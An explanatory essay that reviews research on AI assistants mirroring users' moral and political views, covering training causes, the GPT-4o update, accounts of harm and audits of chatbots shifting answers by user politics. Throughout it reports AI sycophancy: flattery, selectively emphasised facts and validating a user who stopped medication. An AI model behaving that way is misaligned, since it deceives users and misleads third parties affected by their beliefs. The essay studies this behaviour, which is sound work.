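# Is it harmful for an AI assistant to mirror a user's moral and political views?

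## What counts as mirroring a user's views, and what would make it a harm?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude mirrors a user's views when it shifts its answer to a moral or political question toward the view the user appears to hold. Assistants' answers to such questions often depend on who seems to be asking. Mirroring is one form of sycophancy, the wider tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate the user. Whether mirroring harms anyone is less settled than whether it happens, partly because a claim of harm requires a comparison, and people seldom say what they are comparing mirroring with.

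Suppose a user says they support the death penalty and asks whether their state should abolish it. An assistant could agree openly, saying the state should keep it because some murders deserve nothing less. It could instead reply with accurate but selective facts, describing the grief of victims' families and the crimes killers committed after leaving prison, while omitting wrongful convictions and the long dispute over whether executions deter anyone. It could give an even-handed answer that sets out the main positions and the facts each relies on, and it would give an opponent of the death penalty the same answer. Or it could challenge the user, for example by arguing that no court can undo an execution when new evidence turns up.

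One answer can't show that a model is mirroring a user, even if it openly agrees with them. The model might favour the death penalty whoever asks, in which case the problem is its default slant, meaning the way its answers lean when it knows nothing about the user. The test is to keep the question the same and change the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) did something close to this with seven models, comparing each model's independent assessment of an opinion with its reply to the person who held it. When a model had endorsed an opinion only in part, its reply to the holder often moved to full endorsement or to no stance. So a neutral reply to a supporter of the death penalty can also be mirroring, if the same model would have told an undecided user that the state should abolish the penalty.

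### How training and memory produce it

Mirroring is usually explained as a result of training on human ratings. Developers train a model to predict text, fine-tune it on example conversations, and then have people compare its answers and train it toward the kind they prefer. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the standard account, in which the model generalizes from this preference to agreeing with users in general.

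Newer evidence makes that look too simple. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of ratings. In one that Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with the rest ties. In Community Alignment, a five-country collection meant to capture diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 points. For contested moral and interpersonal claims, a category that roughly covers the death penalty, the gap was 19.6 points among public voters on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and 3.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what the developers ask of them.

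The other problem is that models can become sycophantic before they are trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of fine-tuning on example conversations, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. In one test, which comes close to measuring mirroring, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model to pick between two stances. Even before any fine-tuning, when the models were only text predictors, they sided with the user about 72% of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so half the time. That is perhaps unsurprising, since a text that opens with a conservative's life story usually goes on to express conservative opinions.

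On this opinion test, the training stages after fine-tuning raised agreement by 8.7 and 13.9 points in two of the three models. But most of the 13.9-point rise came after preference training, in a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The study still can't rule out some influence from human ratings, because bigger models that had gone through preference training generated a sizable part of the fine-tuning data.

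Developers can also have another model rate answers using a written rubric, but the rubric's wording can cause unintended harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for "social harmony", and the rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on 20 such rubrics, and it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

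A model with this tendency mirrors a user's views only when it has a cue to what they are. The cue may be a stated opinion, as in the death-penalty example, or only an identity. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models toned down their liberal lean when the prompt presented the user as a conservative. Memory also supplies cues, because many assistants place a profile or earlier conversations in front of each new question. Someone who defended executions in March may therefore get a tailored answer in June without restating that view.

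Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this by putting a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before questions aimed at that user. Unwarranted agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the match between profile and question rather than from the extra text. The questions covered facts and self-image as well as morals, and the invented profiles were tidier than an assistant's memory of a real user is likely to be.

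In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 people at US colleges used a chatbot for two weeks and then rated political explanations that two models had written with and without access to those conversations. The explanations moved toward a participant's views only where the model could infer them correctly, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues call this "perspective sycophancy", in which the model adopts the user's ideological outlook without necessarily endorsing anything. The selective-facts answer is an example, and a user would have a hard time spotting it.

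### The GPT-4o update

The problem came to wider public attention after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Axios' *AI sycophancy* describes complaints about gushing compliments and about replies that cheered on users who said they had stopped taking their medication. According to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

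In a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Before the launch, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The episode is a good reason not to treat users' approval as proof that agreement does them no harm.

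The complaints were about flattery and emotional validation, though, and rarely about politics. The affair is evidence that a change in training can quickly make a model more agreeable, but not that political mirroring hurt anyone.

### What only resembles mirroring

If a user asks for a speech against abolishing the death penalty to give at a town meeting, the assistant will write something one-sided. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views, and counts a persuasive essay written at the user's request as performative. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the corresponding document for its models, has a similar rule that the assistant should be balanced by default but should generally argue for any point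 on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks. The assistant has not shifted its answer toward the user's views, because an opponent of the death penalty who asked for the same speech would get it too.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response a worse guide to what is true, for instance by dropping relevant alternatives. Politeness and a friendly manner do not count as such a shift. That seems right as a definition, but a developer who tries to change only a model's manner may also change the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points on prompts in which the user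 stated a belief.

An assistant can also reason from values the user has stated without mirroring them. Someone might write that justice means giving murderers what they deserve, and ask what this implies about abolishing the death penalty. The assistant can work from that premise without adopting it, much as, in Anthropic's example, it can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot. The conclusion may even be unwelcome to the user, because if justice means giving people what they deserve, executing an innocent person is about the worst thing a court can do. This reasoning is honest because both the user and the assistant can see the premise. If the assistant takes the same value from a months-old chat and applies it without saying so, the user no longer knows that the answer depends on it, and the assistant is mirroring.

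Li and colleagues include a fault in their definition of sycophancy. The definition of mirroring here covers only the user's cue and the assistant's shift in response, because including harm would make mirroring harmful by definition.

### Harm, and compared with what

In his work on what the criminal law may forbid, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg understood harm as a setback to a person's interests. An interest is something the person has a stake in, such as health, money or reputation. Whether people also have an interest in holding true beliefs or making up their own minds is more debatable. On this definition, if an agreeing assistant leaves a supporter of the death penalty more certain than before, the change in attitude is a harm only if the added certainty sets back one of that person's interests.

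Whether something is a setback also depends on what it is compared with. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) formally states the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have fared better in the closest possible world without it. For mirroring, there are three natural candidates for that world, and whether the same answer counts as harmful depends on which one is used.

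Whether a mirrored answer harms the user depends on what it is compared with. Without an assistant, the user might have read nothing about abolition, or read a campaign site from their own side. Compared with that, a mirrored answer probably does them little harm and may even teach them something. An even-handed assistant, however, would have given them the case for abolition and warned them where the evidence is disputed. If they have an interest in knowing these things, the mirrored answer set it back. Compared with an assistant that challenges the user, the loss could be greater still, or there could be none, since a person who feels lectured may close the window and learn nothing.

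On this account, harm depends on what would have happened without the event. The baseline therefore depends on which event is being judged, and a critic can't choose whichever baseline is most damning. If the event is the user's decision to open the app, the alternative may be no assistant at all. If it is a company's decision to release a more agreeable model, the alternative is whatever model the company would otherwise have kept running. In the GPT-4o case, that model is known because OpenAI went back to it.

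The comparative account has a known weakness that defenders of mirroring can use. Klocksiem (2022) gives the example of Batman not buying Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, but Batman has not harmed him. Perhaps an assistant that leaves out the case for abolition has likewise only withheld a benefit. That defence is good if the user asked when the vote takes place. It is weaker if the user asked whether the state should abolish the penalty and the assistant presented half of the relevant considerations as an answer.

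*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) discusses a different objection, that the account makes it hard to explain how someone can harm a person while benefiting them. An assistant that explains the state's sentencing law well but slants the moral part both benefits and harms the user. Anyone who calls mirroring harmful should therefore say whether they mean that it leaves the user worse off overall or that it sets back one of their interests.

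Rabenberg, in *Harm*, discusses two other views of harm. A historical view compares a person with how they were before, while Seana Shiffrin's view treats harm as a condition that clashes severely with the person's own will. On either view, it is hard to show that mirroring harms the user. The user usually leaves with at least as much information as they had before, and a pleased user feels no clash with their will, though one who wanted to hear both sides has grounds for complaint. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes being worse off from being badly off. A person whose convictions rest on years of one-sided information could be badly off even if no single conversation made them worse off.

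### Wrongs without harm, and who else has a stake

Mirroring can wrong a user even if it changes nothing in their life, just as a friend who reads your diary and never tells anyone has wronged you. Suppose the user who reads the selective-facts answer already knows every argument it left out, and votes as they would have anyway. None of their interests has suffered, unless they have an interest in not being deceived. But they asked a sincere question and, without being told, got an answer tailored to them. Anthropic's document counts selective emphasis as a way of creating a false impression, and it describes deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening.

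By that standard, open agreement may be the lesser offence, since the user can at least see that the assistant has taken a side. If mirroring does wrong the user, the people who built and released the system are responsible, since software cannot have obligations in the ordinary sense. How serious the wrong is depends on what respect for a person's autonomy requires. Harm can also occur without a wrong. For example, a fair and accurate challenge might keep someone awake for a night. Feinberg required both a setback and a wrong before the criminal law could intervene, but a company deciding how its product should answer can reasonably care about either one alone.

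Users are the most obvious people mirroring could harm, but not the only ones. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reported harms to users from sycophancy in general, including financial loss, emotional dependence and delusional thinking. The listed harm closest to mirroring is "bias reinforcement." Because the list only collects reports, it cannot show how often an assistant's agreement caused these harms.

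Mirroring can harm third parties, who may be affected far more than the user. A prisoner on death row has more at stake in a vote on abolishing the death penalty than anyone who asks a chatbot about it. If mirroring strengthens the user's position, whether that harms the prisoner or a future murder victim depends on facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions, and on which moral view is correct.

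The public also has an interest in voters who have heard the other side's reasons and in institutions that can settle disagreements. One mirrored answer has almost no effect on either, but millions might, even if every user is content and none is individually worse off. The baseline for judging harm also changes at that scale, because the alternative to mirroring may be millions of people hearing the same answer from the same few models.

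## How much do today's assistants mirror moral and political views?

Researchers have measured mirroring since 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models tended to agree with the views users stated in machine-written test questions. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found the same in free-form answers. Measurements from 2026 differ greatly in size. In one, ChatGPT's memory moved its answers about the US midterm elections toward the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how much answers vary), a shift few users would notice. In another, chatbots ended up agreeing with simulated users in 60 to 90% of conversations. The two results are compatible only because the researchers measured different things.

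### Real users with their own chat histories

The small figure comes from *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last four days before the midterms, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Some questions asked for information, such as where Ohio's candidates stand on corporate corruption or how tariffs have affected the country. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. Participants told the researchers their party and ideology, but the researchers didn't give this to ChatGPT, so it could draw only on earlier conversations.

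ChatGPT answered each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats matter because its answers to the same person vary slightly in slant by chance. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on. An answer with memory and one without it differed in slant by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Memory shifted answers toward the participant's own side by 0.10 SD.

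If slant scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size means about 54% of a user's answers with memory on would lean further toward their party than the average answer with memory off, compared with 50% if there were no mirroring. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone barely differed, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, which is a mild form of selective-facts mirroring.

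The results are preliminary, and the Center for Information Technology Policy warns that the numbers may change as it refines its methods and data. They may also understate the effect. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name, rough location and usage data, so the comparison answers may already be somewhat tailored.

The average also combines people who argue about politics with ChatGPT and people who mostly ask it for recipes. The two-week study by Jain and colleagues suggests that this difference matters a lot. The 38 students sent their chatbot an average of 90 queries each, then read two models' guesses at their political views. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. Both models declined to guess far more often about politics than about personality, probably because everyday queries reveal less about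 politics.

The models' explanations of ten policy topics, including abortion and taxes, moved toward a student's views only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Access to the conversations alone made no significant difference.

If ChatGPT could infer the politics of only half the Princeton participants, and shifted its answers only for them, an average shift of 0.10 SD would mean a shift of 0.20 SD for that half. This calculation is hypothetical, but it shows how a small average could hide a larger shift for users who reveal their politics. Jain and colleagues' evidence that mirroring depends on the model guessing a user's politics correctly is limited. The group was small, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign whose politics the model would guess correctly, so students who reveal their politics in ordinary chats may differ from the rest in other ways.

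### Telling the model which side the user is on

Shifts get much larger when the model is told the user's politics instead of having to guess. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, published in *Scientific Reports*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models how far they agreed with each statement in 56 opposing pairs about Brazilian politics. The models were given either no information about the user or a single line saying that the user identifies with the left, or with the right. Repeated runs at different settings gave 47,376 answers.

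All 21 models that Soares and colleagues tested moved toward the user's side. Their index runs from −4 (complete agreement with the left-wing statements over the right-wing ones) to +4 (the reverse). With no information about the user, all but one model scored left of the midpoint. Given a right-wing user, all of them moved substantially to the right, and the great majority crossed the midpoint. Most models moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. However, models wrote the statements, and Soares and colleagues caution that the right-wing ones may have been harder to endorse as worded. The size of the shift is therefore more informative than where each model started.

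Models shifted most on the economy and public security, and less on democratic institutions, corruption and justice. Larger models did not consistently shift more or less than smaller ones. Some of the apparent stability may be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the lowest scores for shifting, but it agreed with more than 90% of all statements regardless of who was asking. A model that agrees with both statements in a contradictory pair will score near the midpoint every time without being even-handed.

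Two features of the design probably inflate the shifts. First, the one-line description of the user was the entire system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), so the models may well have treated it as something they should act on. Second, the models had to pick one of five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no room to explain. An assistant in normal use could set out both sides, but the closest option here was "neutral". The study also covers only one country and single questions, and it measured how models answered, not whether users changed their minds. Yıldırım (2026), in *Yapay zeka modelleri kullanıcıların siyasi görüşlerine göre yanıtlarını değiştirebiliyor*, a report for the Turkish news site Ensonhaber, rightly emphasizes that last limit.

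Similar shifts also appear outside multiple-choice tests, so that format can't explain all of them. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using both five-point scales and open text. Its baseline questions came from national election surveys, whose wording is about as neutral as political questions get. One part of the test, POLI-SHIFT, put a short biography of the user before each question, drawing on 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education.

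Every model with enough data shifted toward the ideology stated in the user's biography, whether liberal or conservative. Stated ideology had a much stronger effect than any of the other four traits. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that models adjust their answers less to a user's presumed politics when told only the user's age or race. It also means that one word in a stored profile may affect a model's answers more than many demographic details.

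A political label and a political opinion are different cues, but most audits use only one or mix them. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated them in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas and turned each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one example, stricter air quality standards bring a 22% rise in renewable energy investment and a 12% rise in factories' compliance spending. Thirteen models commented on such items under four conditions: no information about the user, a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion with no stated identity, and both the description and the opinion. Three AI judges scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

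The models that changed their answers most in response to a user's opinions were not necessarily the ones that changed most in response to a user's identity. This matters when testing an assistant, because a model can look steady when a user argues for a position and still tailor its answer to a profile that calls the user a conservative. To do that, the model has to infer what a conservative would think about air quality rules. Fu and colleagues call this stereotyping, and a conservative who likes the rules would get an answer tailored to views they don't hold.

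When the models had both a label and an opinion, their comments generally shifted by less than the sum of the shifts each cue caused alone. Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political character of their own. This changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far a user could move them. One weakness of the design is that the models were told the analysis was for a user "whose background is provided below", which is a fairly strong hint to use it.

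### Picking up a view from words and arguments

People seldom introduce themselves with a political label, but their choice of words can signal their politics. In another part of POLI-SHIFT, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same question twice with different wording, for example "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The change of terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. Across all ten models, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

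Loaded premises had a bigger effect than vocabulary, with a gap of 1.14 points between questions that opened with, for example, pressure on public services and questions that opened with economic growth. But this gap is weaker evidence of mirroring, because the two premises are different claims and a model could agree with both on the five-point scale without changing its position on immigration policy. The vocabulary test is better controlled, although "illegal" and "undocumented" aren't perfect synonyms.

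Reacting to vocabulary may not be mirroring in the full sense. A model may infer the user's views from a phrase like "illegal immigrants", or it may continue in the style of the texts where that phrase usually appears. The user gets a slanted answer either way, but in the second case, instructing the model not to flatter users might do little to prevent it.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) looked for the same habit in real conversations. They took 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT, and left out those in which the user asked for a particular political perspective. They then counted partisan terms from a list of 60 pairs and scored the user and ChatGPT separately, from −1 for entirely liberal vocabulary to +1 for entirely conservative. When one user's score was a point higher than another's,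 ChatGPT's score was on average 0.32 points higher, after adjusting for topic, country and model version. When they compared different conversations by the same person, the figure was 0.42.

Echoing someone's words is weak evidence of agreeing with them, since people often do it to keep a conversation going. But POLI-SHIFT suggests that the echoed vocabulary may influence the answer. WildChat users also gave the model very little information, since most of their political conversations were a single question and a single reply.

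The main experiment in *AI Pandering* is at the other extreme. Bisbee and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from a far-right populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and with Grok. They never named their ideology but argued for their views and tried to persuade the chatbot. DeepSeek ended a conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had convinced the chatbot and another if it judged that it never would.

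*AI Pandering* found that the chatbots converged on the character's opening view in 60 to 90% of conversations, most often with extreme and confrontational characters. In nearly all combinations of character, tone and topic, the characters held their position in more than four out of five conversations, so the agreement didn't come from both sides compromising.

Still, the headline figure may overstate how much chatbots mirror users' views. DeepSeek both argued with the chatbots and judged the results, so it may have counted a reply like "you raise a fair point" as a win. Most people could also accept many of the opinions it argued for. The mainstream conservative character believed that elections should be "secure, transparent, and trusted by both parties", and the mainstream liberal one that medical professionals and regulators should decide whether vaccines are safe. A chatbot can agree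 with both without contradicting itself. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling, because their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users would.

The more convincing evidence comes from the questions at the end of each session, which were worded identically for every character. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" more than 85% of the time after talking to a centrist or liberal character, but only about 60 to 70% of the time after talking to the far-right one. The rest of its answers to the far-right character tended to mention "concerns" or "allegations" first, or to say that there was no credible evidence of *widespread* fraud, but they mostly weren't false.

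The chatbots mirrored less on vaccines and climate change. ChatGPT almost always said no when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, regardless of who had been arguing with it. Its answer about the main cause of global warming didn't vary with the character's politics either. Grok's answers varied slightly more on both topics. Bisbee and colleagues think the difference depends on how much room a question leaves for hedging and how risky it would be for a company if its chatbot seemed to doubt vaccines. If they are right, mirroring should be strongest on moral and political questions that facts can't settle, such as whether murderers deserve to die.

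Recommendations varied more with the user's politics than factual answers did. Both chatbots suggested different news outlets to liberal and conservative characters, and Grok's book suggestions were almost completely segregated. It recommended conservative authors to the far-right character over 90% of the time and to the far-left one less than 4% of the time. One could defend this as good service to people who want books they will enjoy, but a user who asks what to read to understand immigration has more reason to object.

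### Moral judgments

Most of these tests concern party politics. The results for moral judgments are more mixed, and in one respect they go against the usual worry that assistants approve of everything. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.4 a set of 25 morally ambiguous stories. In one, a financial analyst uses unapproved software for a budget report because he believes it reduces errors. The models had to rate the act in each story from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), replying with a number only. Each model rated each story 33 times with no opinion from the user and 33 times with each of four user opinions (−5, −2, +2 and +5), for a total of 12,375 ratings.

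Zhou and colleagues measured mirroring as the distance by which the model moved closer to the user. With B for the model's average rating when it had no opinion to go on, I for its average after hearing the user's opinion, and T for the user's own rating, the score is

|B − T| − |I − T|

Suppose the model rates the analyst at −1 on its own. If a user's rating of −5 brings the model's down to −2, the distance between them shrinks from 4 to 3 and the score is +1. If a user's rating of +5 also brings the model's down to −2, the distance grows from 6 to 7 and the score is −1, because the model has moved away from the user.

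GPT-5.4's answers moved most consistently toward users who condemned the act, whether mildly or strongly. They moved little toward users who strongly approved, and sometimes moved away from them. The strong opinions came with a claim of "clear consensus", so a model could have been deferring to the supposed majority rather than to the user. Insisting that everyone approves of a dubious act may also make the act look worse. The models replied with only a number, so the test doesn't show how they would have expressed their judgment to a person.

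In a separate part of their study, Jain and colleagues tested whether five models would tell users they had behaved badly. They adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which the forum had decided they were. Each story ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" Without any information about the user, the models failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30 to 73% of replies, depending on the model. Adding a memory profile of a real student raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but didn't change it significantly for GPT 5.1.

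For those first three models, the raw conversations had an effect of between 2 and 12 points, much smaller than that of the profiles distilled from them. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and that instruction may have influenced the answers more than anything the model learned about the student.

The results of the two moral tests are more compatible than they seem. GPT-5.4's users were judging a stranger, while the people in the Reddit stories were asking about themselves. A model that readily joins users in condemning strangers and readily excuses users themselves would produce both results. This is only a guess, because no experiment here tested the same model on both kinds of question. If it is right, it matters for people in a quarrel with the user, who never get to give the assistant their version.

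### Why the results are so far apart

Much of the gap between a tenth of a standard deviation and 60 to 90% arises because the first figure measures a change in answers and the second measures a rate of agreement. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy measured how much an answer changed when memory was on, after allowing for chance variation. The agreement rate in *AI Pandering* is how often a chatbot ended up on the character's side, including every case where it would have agreed with anybody. Measuring mirroring would require subtracting how often the chatbot endorses the same claim for a user with no apparent politics. The fairest comparison with Princeton's figure is the question about illegal voting, where chatbots answered the same question with a plain "no" perhaps 15 to 25 percentage points less often when the character was far-right than when the character was liberal.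 That effect is still much bigger than Princeton's, but the difference is less extreme.

The remaining difference has a lot to do with how much information the model had about the user. Princeton's participants never argued with ChatGPT during the test, and it had only what remained in memory from weeks of unrelated requests. A simulated activist who keeps arguing the same case reveals far more about the user's politics, and so does a one-line statement that the user is on the right. Bisbee and colleagues saw the chatbots' wording move a little closer to the simulated user's with each exchange, as one would expect if models mirror more when they have more information about the user.

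The results depend just as much on which kind of mirroring researchers look for. The Princeton researchers would have found almost no mirroring if they had counted only open endorsements. An index built from "agree" and "disagree", as in the Brazilian study, can't register an answer that gives both sides but spends longer on one. Open agreement is easier to count, but audits that count only that may miss the kind of mirroring ordinary users encounter most often.

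Most of the studies also sent prompts directly to a model, without the company's instructions, memory system or web search that are part of the products people use. The Princeton audit tested ChatGPT as it stood in November 2026, whereas *AI Pandering* used GPT-4o, and Jain and colleagues' political test used two models from the first half of 2025. GPT 5.1 stayed steady in the Reddit test, and the closed models had a lower rate of reversals in POLI-SHIFT, which suggests that mirroring depends partly on developers' choices, though newer models don't necessarily mirror less.

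The Princeton figure is therefore the best available guide to how assistants answer an ordinary political question from a user who has said little. They lean slightly toward the user's side, mostly through emphasis. They are likely to agree much more with a user who states a view and argues for it, though less so on questions with a well-established factual answer. It is unclear how many users argue for their views in this way. Bisbee and colleagues searched several hundred thousand WildChat conversations for people who explicitly called themselves liberal or conservative, and found 39 liberals and 3 conservatives. But WildChat's users were unusual, and they had little reason to describe their politics to a chatbot that might not remember them.

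## Does an agreeing assistant make people more extreme or more certain?

The Princeton audit found that assistants lean slightly toward a user's side, but this matters to the user only if it changes what they think. Researchers have mostly looked for a rise in attitude extremity or in certainty. Extremity is the distance between a person's stated position and the midpoint of the scale, and certainty is how sure the person is of that position. One can rise without the other. A supporter of the death penalty might rate their support at 7 out of 10 both before and after a conversation, but feel much surer of that position afterwards.

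In theory, agreement should make people more certain of what they already think, and most experts expect it to make them more extreme as well. Experiments only partly support this. Chatbots instructed to agree made people's political attitudes slightly more extreme, but an ordinary assistant that measurably favoured its users' side brought their choices closer together.

### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

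In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that agreement can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

Suppose a user is 60% confident that executions deter murder. They expect an argument picked by a fair source to support that view 70% of the time if executions do deter murder, and 30% of the time if they don't. When they hear a supporting argument, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by the ratio of those two chances. One supporting argument raises the odds from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 1.5 × 0.7/0.3 = 3.5, or 78% confidence. Three in a row raise them to about 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

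That is the right conclusion if the source is fair. But an assistant that picks arguments to suit the user would have found three supporting ones whether or not executions deter anyone. The chance of hearing support is 100% in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the user should still be at 60%. All 35 points of extra confidence come from wrongly assuming that the assistant chooses arguments fairly. This can happen even if the user is neither biased nor lazy and every argument they heard is true.

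Batista and Griffiths' own model is a little subtler, because their assistant doesn't always agree. It produces evidence as if the user's stated view were true. Imagine 100 users who are all 60% confident, of whom 60 tell the assistant that executions deter murder and 40 tell it that they don't. The assistant gives a supporting argument to 42 of the 60 (70%) and to 12 of the 40 (30%). So 54 people hear support for deterrence and rise to 78%, while the other 46 hear an argument against it and fall to 39%. The average is still exactly 60%. In general,

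average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

where h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the users knew beforehand and d₁ is what the assistant adds. The two sides are equal because the users expected a supporting argument with a probability of 54%, and 54% of them got one. The assistant has only handed their own expectations back to them.

Individual users fare differently from the average. If each user keeps their initial view and the assistant keeps supplying evidence for it, about 60 of the 100 end up nearly certain that executions deter murder, and about 40 nearly certain that they don't. The split would be the same whichever group was right. With a fair source, all 100 would gradually approach the correct answer.

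One defence is for the user to doubt the assistant's fairness. Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be fair or to always agree. One supporting argument then raises their confidence from 60% to only 66%. A second raises it to 67%, but a third brings it back to 66%, because a long run of agreement suggests that the assistant always agrees.

Suspicion protects users less when the assistant agrees only some of the time. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a perfectly rational user and a chatbot. In each round, the chatbot had two pieces of evidence and could mention one. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one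 that always flattered and could invent evidence. Flattery in one reply out of ten was enough to raise the rate above the impartial chatbot's.

Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem without removing it, since the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics that a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

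These results describe idealized people, and the size of the effect depends on made-up numbers. They also apply only to questions that have a true answer and some agreement on what counts as evidence for it. Whether the death penalty deters murder fits that description better than whether murderers deserve to die. Still, a lot of political conviction rests on factual claims like the one about deterrence, and ordinary assistants seem to mirror users most often by selecting facts.

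### A test with number sequences

To test whether real people behave like the model, Batista and Griffiths had 557 participants play a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, stated their guess, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

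The researchers varied what the model did between rounds. If a participant had guessed "up by two", one version gave a sequence that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12, and another gave one that didn't fit, such as 2-8-14. A third took sequences from a random list of even numbers, regardless of the guess. A fourth was told to praise the participant's thinking, and the fifth was ordinary GPT-5.1 with no instructions about choosing sequences.

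Of the people who got random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those who got sequences that contradicted their guess, 11.8% of those who got praise, 8.4% of those who got sequences that confirmed their guess and 5.9% of those who used the ordinary model. Confidence rose by 9.5 points among people whose guesses the model deliberately confirmed and by 5.4 points among users of the ordinary model. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw their guesses contradicted and by 56.8 points among those who got random sequences. So the ordinary model, which nobody had asked to agree, left people about as confident and about as unlikely to find the rule as the model told to confirm their guesses.

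Sequences chosen without regard to the user's guess clearly helped, doing twice as well as sequences chosen to refute it. This is probably because a refuting sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "up by two" but still fits "up by equal steps" or "going up", whereas a random sequence breaks several of these guesses at once. The difference between confirming and refuting sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) was small enough to be chance.

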